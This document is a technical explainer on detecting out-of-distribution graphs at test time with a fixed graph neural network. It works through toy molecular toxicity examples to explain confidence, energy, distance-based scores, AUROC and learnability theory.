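# Detecting out-of-distribution graphs at test time with a fixed graph neural network

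## What does a graph classifier do with a graph unlike its training data?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that link them. Chemists use such networks to predict from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic, and other users apply them to proteins, payment records and social networks. A network that classifies whole graphs learns from labelled examples and is then used on unlabelled graphs. It assigns a class to every graph, including those from a different population than the training examples. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying these graphs. Test-time detection keeps the trained network's weights fixed and uses a separate procedure to compute a score for each incoming graph and compare it with a threshold.

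Most of the examples below come from chemistry. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, observe that researchers usually test molecular models on data from the training distribution, but real use often involves molecules further from it. The gap can be wide, as with the models in *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, which cover more than 100,000 marketed chemicals, most of which lack good toxicity data.

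### From atoms to a class probability

Two tables of numbers describe a graph with n nodes. The adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers describing each node. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) compares models in which nodes usually stand for atoms and edges for bonds, and the features record properties such as atom type and formal charge. The simplest way to encode atom type is to give each type its own column in X and put a 1 in the column that matches the atom and a 0 in the others.

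Without its hydrogens, which chemists often leave out, nitromethane is a nitrogen atom bonded to one carbon and two oxygens. With feature columns in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, the carbon's features are (1, 0, 0), the nitrogen's are (0, 1, 0) and each oxygen's are (0, 0, 1). With the atoms in the order C, N, O, O, the rows of the adjacency matrix A are 0100, 1011, 0100 and 0100. The molecule is a fair toy example for toxicity because its nitrogen and two oxygens form a nitro group, which *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) gives as an example of a substructure often associated with mutagenicity.

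The network's basic operation is message passing, which updates each node's vector using that vector and those of the node's neighbours. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) splits this operation into aggregating the neighbours' vectors and combining the result with the node's own vector. The paper's Graph Isomorphism Network sums the neighbours' vectors, adds the node's own vector, and transforms the result with a small neural network whose weights are learned. The example below keeps the sum but reduces the small network to one layer with two outputs, using weights invented for illustration. The first output is the carbon entry minus the oxygen entry, and the second is the nitrogen entry plus the oxygen entry minus the carbon entry. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative output with zero.

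| Atom | Own features | Sum over neighbours | Total | After weights and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2) |

After one layer, each atom's vector reflects that atom and the atoms it bonds to. Each additional layer would extend this reach by one bond. The two oxygens end with the same vector because their surroundings are the same.

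A graph classifier needs one vector for the whole molecule, so it pools the node vectors. Summing the last column gives (1, 6), and averaging it gives (0.25, 1.5). Neither result depends on the order in which the atoms are listed, as pooling requires, because a molecule's atoms have no natural order. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve how many nodes of each kind a graph contains, while a mean preserves only their proportions. Two separate copies of nitromethane in one graph would double the sum to (2, 12) and leave the mean unchanged. Researchers have built far more elaborate pooling schemes, but the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that a plain sum or mean remains hard to beat on many graph-classification benchmarks.

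The pooled vector is called the graph's embedding, and the part of the network that produces it is called the encoder. An output layer turns the embedding into one raw number, called a logit, for each class. Here, the toxic logit is half the embedding's second entry, minus its first entry, and the non-toxic logit is the first entry. The embedding (1, 6) therefore gives a toxic logit of 2 and a non-toxic logit of 1.

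Softmax converts logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Here e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the toxic class gets 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and the non-toxic class 0.27. (Many toxicity models have a single logit and a sigmoid function instead. With two classes this is the same calculation, applied to the difference between the logits.)

### Why every input gets a known class

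A softmax classifier assigns every graph to one of its training classes, even a graph unlike any in the training data. Its outputs are positive and sum to one over those classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Whatever the graph's embedding, the classifier reports a class with the highest probability. In their paper on *ToxLens*, a toxicity-prediction framework, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) object that binary classifiers commonly have to label every molecule toxic or non-toxic, even one far from the training data.

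Suppose the toy network was trained only on compounds of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen, and now receives fluoroform, a carbon bonded to three fluorines and a hydrogen. With the hydrogen left out, the molecule has four atoms in the same star shape as nitromethane. The feature table has no column for fluorine, so each fluorine enters as (0, 0, 0). After the neighbour sum, all four atoms carry (1, 0, 0), because the fluorines add nothing to the carbon's features and each fluorine receives the carbon's. The weights turn each of these into (1, 0), the pooled sum is (4, 0), and the logits are −4 for toxic and 4 for non-toxic. Softmax gives "non-toxic" a probability of 0.9997.

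This prediction is much more confident than the one for nitromethane, but it isn't based on any fluorine chemistry. The encoding dropped the fluorines, and message passing then copied the carbon's features into the gaps. Real models can fail in similar ways, though seldom this crudely, because real feature tables often include a column for "other" atoms and real networks have many more weights. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods*, a study of organic liquids, describes a similar failure in models that use fingerprints, which are fixed-length vectors recording the substructures in a molecule. A fragment absent from training activates no informative entry in the vector.

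So a high probability is poor evidence that the input was familiar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) calls the softmax probability a misleading proxy for confidence when viewed in isolation. (Comparing such values across many inputs can still be informative, which is how confidence and energy scores work.)

Strømme and colleagues found that toxicity models predicted less well on molecules unlike their training data, though still well above chance. They split their test molecules into four equal groups by fingerprint similarity to the closest training molecule. Averaged over 11 toxicity endpoints, the probability that the model ranked a random toxic molecule above a random non-toxic one was 0.86 in the most similar group and 0.77 in the least similar. Guessing would give 0.5. Calibration error, the typical gap between stated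 probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The ranking probability fell from 0.96 to 0.71 for one oestrogen-receptor endpoint but varied only modestly for bacterial mutagenicity.

Developers can train a model to abstain from making a prediction. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* mentions one example, an acute-toxicity model for PFAS (a large family of fluorinated industrial chemicals) that Feinstein and colleagues built with an abstention layer. A fixed classifier without such a layer needs a separate mechanism to reject inputs.

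### What counts as unfamiliar

A graph is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the population on which the network was trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a population that the people applying the network choose to treat as outside it. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* gives an example of this choice from a competition to predict which molecules bind to which proteins. The training molecules consisted of chemical building blocks around a triazine core, a ring of carbon and nitrogen atoms. Test molecules with new combinations of the same blocks around the same core counted as ID and made up 66% of the test set. Another 30% had new blocks and no triazine core, and counted as OOD. The remaining 4% had new blocks around the triazine core, and the organisers classed them as "near distribution", though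 another application could reasonably count them as ID or OOD. Binding predictions got worse with distance from the training set, by amounts that varied from protein to protein.

Toxicity researchers make unfamiliar test sets in a similar way. Suárez-Barro and colleagues explain that splitting a dataset at random leaves closely related molecules in both the training and test sets, which inflates the model's test score. A scaffold split groups molecules by their core ring structure and puts each group entirely in one set or the other. Two cores can still count as different when they are nearly identical, so a new scaffold is only a rough proxy for new chemistry.

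Researchers also distinguish two ways in which a graph can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the graph belongs to a class absent from the training data, as when a classifier trained on five enzyme families is given a member of a sixth. In a covariate shift, the graph belongs to a class from the training data, but its features or structure follow a different distribution. The fluoroform case is a covariate shift because the molecule is either toxic or non-toxic, and the network has a label for both. The same is true of any unfamiliar chemical family given to a toxic/non-toxic classifier. The network can output the correct label but has little basis for choosing it.

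The distinction affects what a detector should flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, considers a graph of a known class from a new domain. That graph is ID if the detector is meant to catch only unknown classes, but OOD if it is meant to catch anything from outside the original domain.

### Scores, errors and the AUROC

An OOD score is a number computed for a test graph. In this report, as in Cai and colleagues' work, a higher score means the graph is more likely OOD. Quantities that run in the opposite direction, such as the probability of the predicted class, need a minus sign first. A detector declares a graph OOD when the graph's score reaches a threshold. *From Subtle to Significant* (2026) states this rule formally for the test-time setting.

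The false-alarm rate is the share of ID graphs that the detector declares OOD, and the miss rate is the share of OOD graphs that it accepts as ID. Suppose three ID graphs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD graphs score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If the detector flags scores at or above 0.7, it raises no false alarms and misses one of the three OOD graphs. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches every OOD graph but also flags two of the three ID graphs.

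To compare scores without committing to a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD graph scores above a randomly chosen ID graph, with a tie counting as half. (The ToxLens rankings above are AUROCs too, with toxic and non-toxic molecules in place of OOD and ID graphs. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.) With three graphs on each side there are nine pairs to check:

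| | ID 0.1 | ID 0.3 | ID 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.3 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| OOD 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OOD 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or about 83%. An uninformative score would average 50%. Negating the scores by mistake would turn every win into a loss and drop the AUROC to 17%, so a value far below 50% often means that the score separates the groups but has the wrong sign.

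AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying them all by a thousand would leave the AUROC at 83% but make the old threshold of 0.7 useless. A good AUROC therefore doesn't determine where to set the threshold or how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce.

### Judging a whole graph or a node inside one

In the cases so far, each molecule is one sample and is judged ID or OOD as a whole. Its atoms may have no ID or OOD labels of their own. Methyl nitrite has the same carbon, nitrogen and two oxygens as nitromethane, but they form a chain, carbon–oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen. The two molecules have the same four feature rows and differ only in their adjacency matrices. A graph can thus be OOD even when every node in it is of a familiar type, as Cai and colleagues point out for graphs in general.

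Node-level detection tests whether a single node in a larger graph is OOD, for instance one transaction in a payment network that links it to accounts and devices. Edges often connect ID and OOD nodes in the same graph, and message passing mixes their vectors. In the four-atom example, replacing one oxygen of nitromethane with an atom that the feature table cannot represent changes the nitrogen's total from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 1). The nitrogen is as familiar as before, but its vector has changed because of its neighbour. After a second layer, the carbon's vector can change as well.

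Separate molecules do not affect one another in this way because no edges connect them. Whole-graph detection is difficult for a different reason, which is that pooling merges the representations of a few unusual nodes with those of the ordinary ones. Node-level experiments usually don't use pooling, so their results are only indirect evidence about whole graphs.

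## What exactly is the detector asked to decide?

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *GOODAT*, gave the test-time task a formal definition. Given a trained graph neural network f and a test graph G, a detector D reports:

- OOD if D(f, G) ≥ η
- ID if D(f, G) < η

The parameters of f stay fixed throughout.

In the nitromethane example, f consists of the message-passing layer, the pooling step and the output layer, and G is a molecule's pair of tables A and X. D(f, G) is the OOD score and η is the threshold. The definition doesn't specify how D uses f, so a detector can run f on G, run it on an altered copy of G, or use the intermediate vectors that f computes.

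The detector has to decide where G came from, and the right answer doesn't depend on whether f classifies G correctly. An ID graph that f misclassifies is still ID, so flagging it is a false alarm. And f may well classify an OOD graph correctly. For example, the toxicity models that Strømme and colleagues tested did better than chance even on the molecules least like their training data.

Wang and colleagues also assume that every test graph comes from either the ID distribution or the OOD distribution. Their definition has no in-between category for graphs like the "near distribution" molecules in the binding competition, so anyone applying it has to classify them as ID or OOD.

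### Versions of the definition

Other papers write the rule differently. *From Subtle to Significant*, which introduces a detector called SIGOOD, leaves f out of the notation and describes D as measuring the discrepancy between the test graph and the ID data. SIGOOD has no ID data at test time, however, so its information about the ID population has to come from the network's weights or the test graphs. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present a detector called BaCa in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries*, name the two distributions explicitly and define a score but no threshold. Cai and colleagues give the most general version, which covers nodes as well as graphs and doesn't require a fixed network.

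| Source | Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OOD if D(f, G) ≥ η | f fixed; no training data |
| *From Subtle to Significant* | OOD if D(G) ≥ τ | no training data or task labels |
| Hou and colleagues | score S = D(f, G), higher for OOD | f trained on ID graphs without class labels |
| Cai and colleagues | OOD if S(z) > τ, for a node or graph z | ID distribution and OOD target both specified |

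The choice between ≥ and > matters only for scores equal to the threshold. In the earlier AUROC example, one ID graph and one OOD graph both scored 0.3. With the threshold at 0.3, ≥ flags both and > flags neither. The survey's "specified OOD target" is a more important difference, because without it we cannot count a detector's errors.

### Naming the OOD target

Suppose a network can classify proteins from bacteria into five enzyme families. The test set contains 100 bacterial proteins from those families, 100 mammalian proteins from the same families, and 100 mammalian proteins from a sixth family. Under a semantic target, only the sixth family is OOD. Under a source target, everything that isn't bacterial is OOD. A detector flags some proteins from each group (the numbers are invented):

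| Test graphs | Flagged | Semantic target | Source target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bacterial, known families | 5 | ID | ID |
| 100 mammalian, known families | 60 | ID | OOD |
| 100 mammalian, sixth family | 80 | OOD | OOD |

For the semantic target, the false-alarm rate is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%, and the miss rate is 20%. For the source target, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The network, the scores and the threshold are the same in both cases. Flagging fewer graphs in the middle row would lower the false-alarm rate for the semantic target but raise the miss rate for the source target.

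A toxic/non-toxic classifier has a label for every molecule, so no molecule is OOD under a semantic target. Rejecting unfamiliar chemistry requires a source target and a definition of which chemistry counts as familiar.

The papers are not always clear about what the detector must decide. Wang and colleagues introduce OOD graphs as graphs from unknown classes, but they define the task as deciding which distribution a graph G came from. Hou and colleagues also test whether the detector can identify a graph's source, using pairs of datasets such as the molecule collections ClinTox and LIPO, with one as ID and the other as OOD. Cai and colleagues point out that node features, connectivity and the mix of classes can all differ at once between two collections, so success on such a pair doesn't show which difference the detector responded to.

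Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* for dropping the semantic target, because "semantics" is hard to define rigorously and it is simpler to treat every case as telling two distributions apart. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but someone still has to choose the two distributions. For example, a laboratory that wants to accept known enzyme families from any species has to count mammalian proteins as ID, even though the network never trained on them.

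### Why one graph may not reveal its source

With the target named, the detector has to decide which of two populations a graph came from. Suppose, for simplicity, that it can use only the number of rings in a molecule, and that the two populations have these invented proportions:

| Rings | Share of ID molecules | Share of OOD molecules | OOD share ÷ ID share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
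| One | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Three or more | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

Molecules with three or more rings are ten times as common in the OOD population as in the ID population. But the two distributions overlap, since one in twenty ID molecules also has that many rings, and their ring count does not distinguish them from the OOD ones.

Using the whole graph would reduce the overlap but might not remove it. Two chemical catalogues can both contain nitromethane, and a detector can't tell from its structure which catalogue it came from. A network can also create overlap by giving different graphs the same embedding, as mean pooling did for one and two copies of nitromethane. *From Subtle to Significant* lists overlap between ID and OOD embeddings as the first difficulty of the test-time task.

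The detector can at best estimate a probability, which also depends on how common OOD graphs are. Let α be the share of OOD graphs among those arriving, and let LR be the ratio in the last column of the table. Zhang and Wischik give the probability as

P(OOD | G) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR)).

For a molecule with three or more rings, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 10. If half of the incoming molecules are OOD, the probability that this one is OOD is 91%. That probability falls to 53% if a tenth are OOD, and to 9% if one in a hundred is. The detector could be certain only about a kind of graph that never occurs in one of the two populations.

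### The best possible test

LR is called the likelihood ratio. In general, it is p_out(G) / p_in(G), the probability (or probability density) of G in the OOD population divided by its probability in the ID population. A likelihood-ratio test flags G when this ratio is high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, as stated in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019), establishes that any test with a lower miss rate than a likelihood-ratio test must have a higher false-alarm rate.

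The table makes it easy to see why. Flagging a ring count adds its ID share to the false-alarm rate and its OOD share to the detection rate, so the likelihood ratio is the number of detections gained per false alarm. The best strategy is to start with the highest ratio and work down:

- Flagging three or more rings catches 50% of OOD molecules, with 5% false alarms.
- Adding two rings brings the totals to 80% and 20%.
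- Adding one ring brings them to 95% and 50%.

The likelihood ratio has the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate, so it also has the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes. In this example, that AUROC is 86%, and no detector that uses only ring counts can exceed that, however large its network.

The ratio contains p_out, but the detector's designer rarely knows what the OOD population looks like. Suppose the unfamiliar molecules come from a chain-rich population, with shares of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 for none, one, two, and three or more rings. The likelihood ratios are then 1.6, 0.5, 0.27 and 0.2. The order has reversed, so the best test would first flag molecules with no rings, the most common kind in the ID population. The score that reached 86% on the ring-rich population reaches only 34% here, although the ID population and the network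 are unchanged.

A common fallback is to flag whatever is rare in the ID population. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors in effect do this, because they estimate only the ID density and assume that OOD inputs are spread uniformly. With a uniform OOD population, each row of the table would have an OOD share of 0.25, and the ratios would run from 0.5 for no rings to 5 for three or more. That order is correct when the OOD molecules are ring-rich but wrong when they are chain-rich.

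Zhang and Wischik show the same failure with normal distributions. In their example, ID values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values have mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation, so the OOD values cluster where the ID density is highest. If the OOD standard deviation is 0.1, a score that rises as the ID density falls has an AUROC of about 6%, and reversing its sign gives 94%. They use this example to explain a puzzling result from Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

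Some researchers replace the missing p_out with a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds one from auxiliary outlier images, because the true p_out would have to cover every possible class outside the training set. The resulting likelihood ratio is optimal for those outliers but may not be optimal for other OOD data.

Even a score defined without p_out implies some assumption about it. Zhang and Wischik show this for entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Ranking inputs by their entropy H is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test that uses a proxy for p_out proportional to e^H × p_in. With two classes, e^H is 1 for a completely confident prediction and 2 for an even split. The implied OOD population contains the same graphs as the ID population, but those with less confident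 predictions are up to twice as heavily represented. (Other increasing functions of H give the same ranking, so the exact factor isn't important.) This assumption is plausible for some applications, but it doesn't fit fluoroform, which the toy classifier called non-toxic with near certainty.

### What ID examples alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), examine when a designer can avoid choosing a proxy by learning from enough ID data. An algorithm receives labelled ID examples, but no OOD examples, and returns a rule that assigns each test input either to a known class or to a single "OOD" class. A domain is a pair of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if one algorithm's expected error approaches the best attainable error as the number of examples grows, at a common rate for every domain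 in the collection.

Overlap is the first obstacle. For any fixed rule, the total error is (1 − α) times the false-alarm rate plus α times the miss rate, so it plots as a straight line against α. In the first ring table, the best rule is to flag nothing when α is 1%, flag molecules with two or more rings when α is 50%, and flag everything when α is 99%. Because the best rule changes with α, the lowest attainable error plots as a bent line. An algorithm that receives only ID examples has no information about α, so it must return the same rule in all three cases, and no single rule achieves the lowest error in all of them. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap rules out learnability whenever one available rule achieves zero false alarms and another achieves zero misses. They also plotted error against α for an energy-based detector trained on 15,000 to 25,000 examples, and it stayed on a straight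 line.

They conclude that detection isn't learnable over the collection of all possible domains, for any non-trivial set of rules. Judging detectors by AUROC instead would remove the dependence on α, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility theorems for that measure too. The two ring examples suggest why, since their ID populations are identical and any algorithm would learn the same ranking from both, even though the best ranking for one is the reverse of the best ranking for the other.

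Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem in general. A finite training sample leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be OOD or an ID example of a kind not yet sampled. Fang and colleagues show that for detectors built on fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, detection over all non-overlapping domains is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Molecules of limited size with a fixed list of atom types form a finite set, but no training set comes close to covering it, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples grows without limit.

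The positive results need stronger assumptions. Detection becomes learnable under suitable conditions if OOD inputs always lie more than some distance τ from the ID region, a case known as far-OOD. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe a general procedure that flags every input that could be OOD given the examples so far. In the far-OOD case, this means accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This detector never misses an OOD input, and its false-alarm rate shrinks as training examples fill the ID region. The number of examples it needs can depend on the ID distribution, unless the ID region has a bounded size. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that a lack of overlap does not guarantee learnability even under this more lenient definition, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.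 Learnability is guaranteed if the densities are also sufficiently smooth.

These theorems concern the worst case over a collection of domains, so they do not imply that a detector will fail on a particular pair of populations. The ring-count score, for example, reaches 86% despite overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs. With a fixed graph network, the gap has to exist between embeddings, and the training objective of a network trained only to separate toxic from non-toxic molecules did not reward creating one. The distance rule also needs stored ID examples to measure from, which a test-time detector may not have.

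### What "fixed" means, and why anyone wants it

A network is fixed if neither its weights nor the running averages in its normalisation layers change during detection. Updating those averages would alter later predictions even if the weights stayed the same. The input may change, though, and the detector may have adjustable parameters of its own. Wang and colleagues learn a mask over each test graph, SIGOOD trains a small add-on network, and BaCa maintains two collections of reference examples. Updating such references changes the score function even when the encoder is frozen, as Cai and colleagues observe, so the same graph can get different scores at different times.

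One reason to keep the network fixed is that the classifier still assigns every molecule the same toxicity probability as before, provided the original input is also unchanged. A company that has already validated the classifier can add a detector without validating those predictions again, although it still has to decide what to do with the molecules the detector flags.

Another reason to keep the network fixed is to save computation. Wang and colleagues object that many earlier detectors required users to train an additional graph network from scratch. A fixed network avoids this, but methods that learn at test time still require some additional computation. Hou and colleagues criticise GOODAT for having to optimise its mask during inference, which they say may limit its stability in real-time use. BaCa also has parameters to train at test time.

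The training data may also be unavailable. *From Subtle to Significant* mentions privacy, storage and deployment constraints, and Wang and colleagues give the example of federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. This condition is separate from having fixed weights. For example, AAGOD, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues discuss, keeps the network fixed but uses training graphs to learn how to adjust the strength of a graph's edges.

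Wang and colleagues add that some platforms keep a model's architecture private, so users cannot modify it. This is a good argument against methods that alter the network, but it only partly supports their own method, because fitting the mask by gradient descent requires the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. A service that returns only predictions would not normally supply these.

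In many of these papers, the fixed network isn't a classifier. Hou and colleagues start from an encoder trained on ID graphs without class labels. It has no class logits, so softmax confidence isn't available, and BaCa takes its initial score from the loss function used in training. SIGOOD adds an output layer with two logits, meant to represent ID and OOD, and computes energy from those. Results with such encoders are relevant to a fixed classifier but may not carry over, because training on labels tends to make a network discard differences that don't help it tell the classes apart. Training without labels also gives the encoder no information about which classes are known, so it doesn't specifically train the encoder to separate new classes from new domains.

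### What else the detector may use

Methods that all keep the network fixed can still differ in what other data they need. The main possibilities are:

| Available to the detector | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| The fixed network and one test graph | Scores from the network's outputs and internal vectors for that graph |
| Also a batch of unlabelled test graphs | Comparing incoming graphs with each other; fitting extra parameters to them |
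| Also held-out ID graphs | Measuring how ID graphs score, and setting a threshold accordingly |
| Also the training data | Distances to training embeddings; fitting extra parameters to known ID graphs |

Real applications don't always follow this order. A laboratory that screens one molecule at a time might have many held-out ID molecules but no batch of test molecules.

With only the network and one graph, a detector cannot estimate either p_in or p_out, so it depends entirely on what training has left in the weights. A batch of test graphs can help considerably if ID examples are also available. Suppose 20% of incoming molecules come from the chain-rich population and the rest are ID. Molecules with no rings then make up 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 56% of the batch, compared with 50% of the ID population, so they are 1.12 times as common as expected. For molecules with one, two, and three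 or more rings, the ratios are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.84. These ratios rank the four groups in the same order as the true likelihood ratios, without using any OOD labels. This works in general because a graph's frequency in the batch divided by its frequency in the ID population is (1 − α) + α × LR, where α is the OOD fraction of the batch, and this rises with LR.

In practice, the comparison is much harder. Several hundred molecules would be enough to show that ringless ones are over-represented, but distinguishing 0.85 from 0.84 would take more than a hundred thousand. Graphs also vary in far more ways than ring count. If the mix of ID molecules changes over time, the method will wrongly flag that change as OOD data. And without any ID examples, the batch gives only the combined frequencies, and there are no ID frequencies to divide them by.

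BaCa uses batches and carries its references over from one batch to the next, so its score for a graph depends on which graphs came before it. The notation D(f, G) does not show this dependence. CGOD, another method in the survey by Cai and colleagues, uses two separate sets of ID graphs, one to fit its score and one to calibrate its decisions.

Developers can also use OOD examples indirectly, by tuning a method's settings on them. According to Cai and colleagues, the reported experiments with EnergyDef, a node-level detector, used OOD validation data to choose between models. A detector tuned this way may need no OOD examples during use, but its results still benefited from information about the OOD data.

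### Related tasks

Anomaly detection identifies departures from what counts as normal in an application. This is the same as OOD detection if "normal" means the ID population, but a rare ID molecule can be an anomaly without being OOD. Zhang and Wischik similarly consider low ID density a reasonable sign that something is an outlier, but not that it came from a particular other distribution.

Open-set recognition means rejecting inputs from unknown classes and assigning the rest to the correct known class. A test-time detector with a semantic target can do the rejecting, while the fixed classifier classifies the remaining inputs.

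OOD generalisation aims to make predictions accurate on shifted data. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (Ju, Yi and colleagues, 2024) treats it and OOD detection as the two main responses to unfamiliar graphs. For molecules from a new chemical family, a generalisation method would aim to predict toxicity correctly, while a detector would flag the molecules for a chemist to test.

Test-time adaptation, or test-time training, aims to improve predictions, usually by updating some of the network's weights on the incoming data. SIGOOD also learns from test graphs but applies this learning to the OOD score, so it doesn't improve the original classifier's predictions.

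## How is an OOD score read from a fixed network?

A post-hoc score is a formula applied to the node vectors, embedding or logits that a fixed network computes, with no further gradient training. Two of the four standard formulas use the logits and two use the embedding. All four come from work on image classifiers, and they apply directly to whole graphs because a graph, like an image, has one embedding and one set of logits.

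### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The OOD score is −p_max, where p_max is the probability of the predicted class. The rationale is that a classifier tends to spread its probability more evenly over the classes when an input has little in common with the training examples.

Energy, which Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020, uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁ to z_C, one for each of C classes, the energy is

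E = −log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_C).

The logarithm is the natural one, and higher energy means the graph is more likely OOD. Three pairs of logits show how the two scores differ:

| Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | −4.02 |
| (8, 4) | 0.982 | −8.02 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.55 | −1.10 |

Both scores rank (0.5, 0.3) as the most likely to be OOD, but only energy separates the other two. Adding 4 to both logits of (4, 0) gives (8, 4). This multiplies every exponential and their sum by e⁴, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Energy doesn't divide by that sum, so it falls by 4. In general, E = log p_max − z_max, where z_max is the largest logit, so energy depends on both the confidence and the size of the top logit.

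Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, give a reason to expect this size to be informative. The usual training loss for an example of class y is −log p_y, and they prove that reducing it by gradient descent tends to lower the energy of ID examples. For a single small step applied directly to the logits, the change in energy is proportional to the sum of the squared class probabilities, minus p_y. For nitromethane, with probabilities of 0.73 for "toxic" and 0.27 for "non-toxic", the sum of squares is 0.61. If "toxic" is the correct label, the difference is 0.61 − 0.73 = −0.12 and the energy falls. If "non-toxic" is correct, the difference is 0.61 − 0.27 = +0.34 and the energy rises. The energy therefore falls on examples the network already classifies correctly, which usually make up most of the training set by the end of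 training.

The proof doesn't cover OOD graphs, whose energies depend on the same weights and may also fall. In the toy network, fluoroform has an energy of −4.00 and nitromethane −2.31, so energy, like confidence, wrongly ranks the unfamiliar molecule as more familiar.

Energy is also ambiguous for the many toxicity models that have a single logit z and a sigmoid. Such a model is equivalent to a two-class model with logits (z, 0) or (z/2, −z/2), and these give different energies. With (z, 0), a confidently toxic molecule (z = 4) has an energy of −4.02 and a confidently non-toxic one (z = −4) has an energy of −0.02, so the detector would flag the confidently non-toxic molecules first. With (z/2, −z/2), both have an energy of −2.02, and energy always gives the same ranking as confidence.

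Cai and colleagues give a more general formula for the energy, which divides the logits by a temperature T before taking exponentials and multiplies the logarithm by T. The table uses T = 1. At very low temperatures the energy approaches −z_max, and at very high temperatures it ranks graphs by their average logit.

### Distances between embeddings

Even without class logits, a detector can compare a test graph's embedding h with stored information about ID embeddings.

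Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score in 2018. It requires the mean embedding μ_c of each ID class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the embeddings vary around those means. The score is the smallest value, over the classes, of

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

This squared distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where ID embeddings vary a lot. Suppose a class has mean (3, 6), with a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between them. The embedding (6, 6) is 3 units from the mean, which is one standard deviation in the first coordinate, so its score is 1. The embedding (3, 7.5) is closer, at 1.5 units, but that is three standard deviations in the second coordinate, so its score is 9.

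The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single elliptical cloud of embeddings, with the same shape for every class. If the embeddings are normally distributed in this way, the best possible classifier is a linear output layer followed by softmax, which is what most networks have. But such a network can also classify well when the embeddings of each class form several clumps, and the class mean may then lie in an empty region between the clumps.

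The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the k-th closest stored ID embedding, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the ID distribution. Using the 20th or 50th neighbour instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. Many implementations first scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters.

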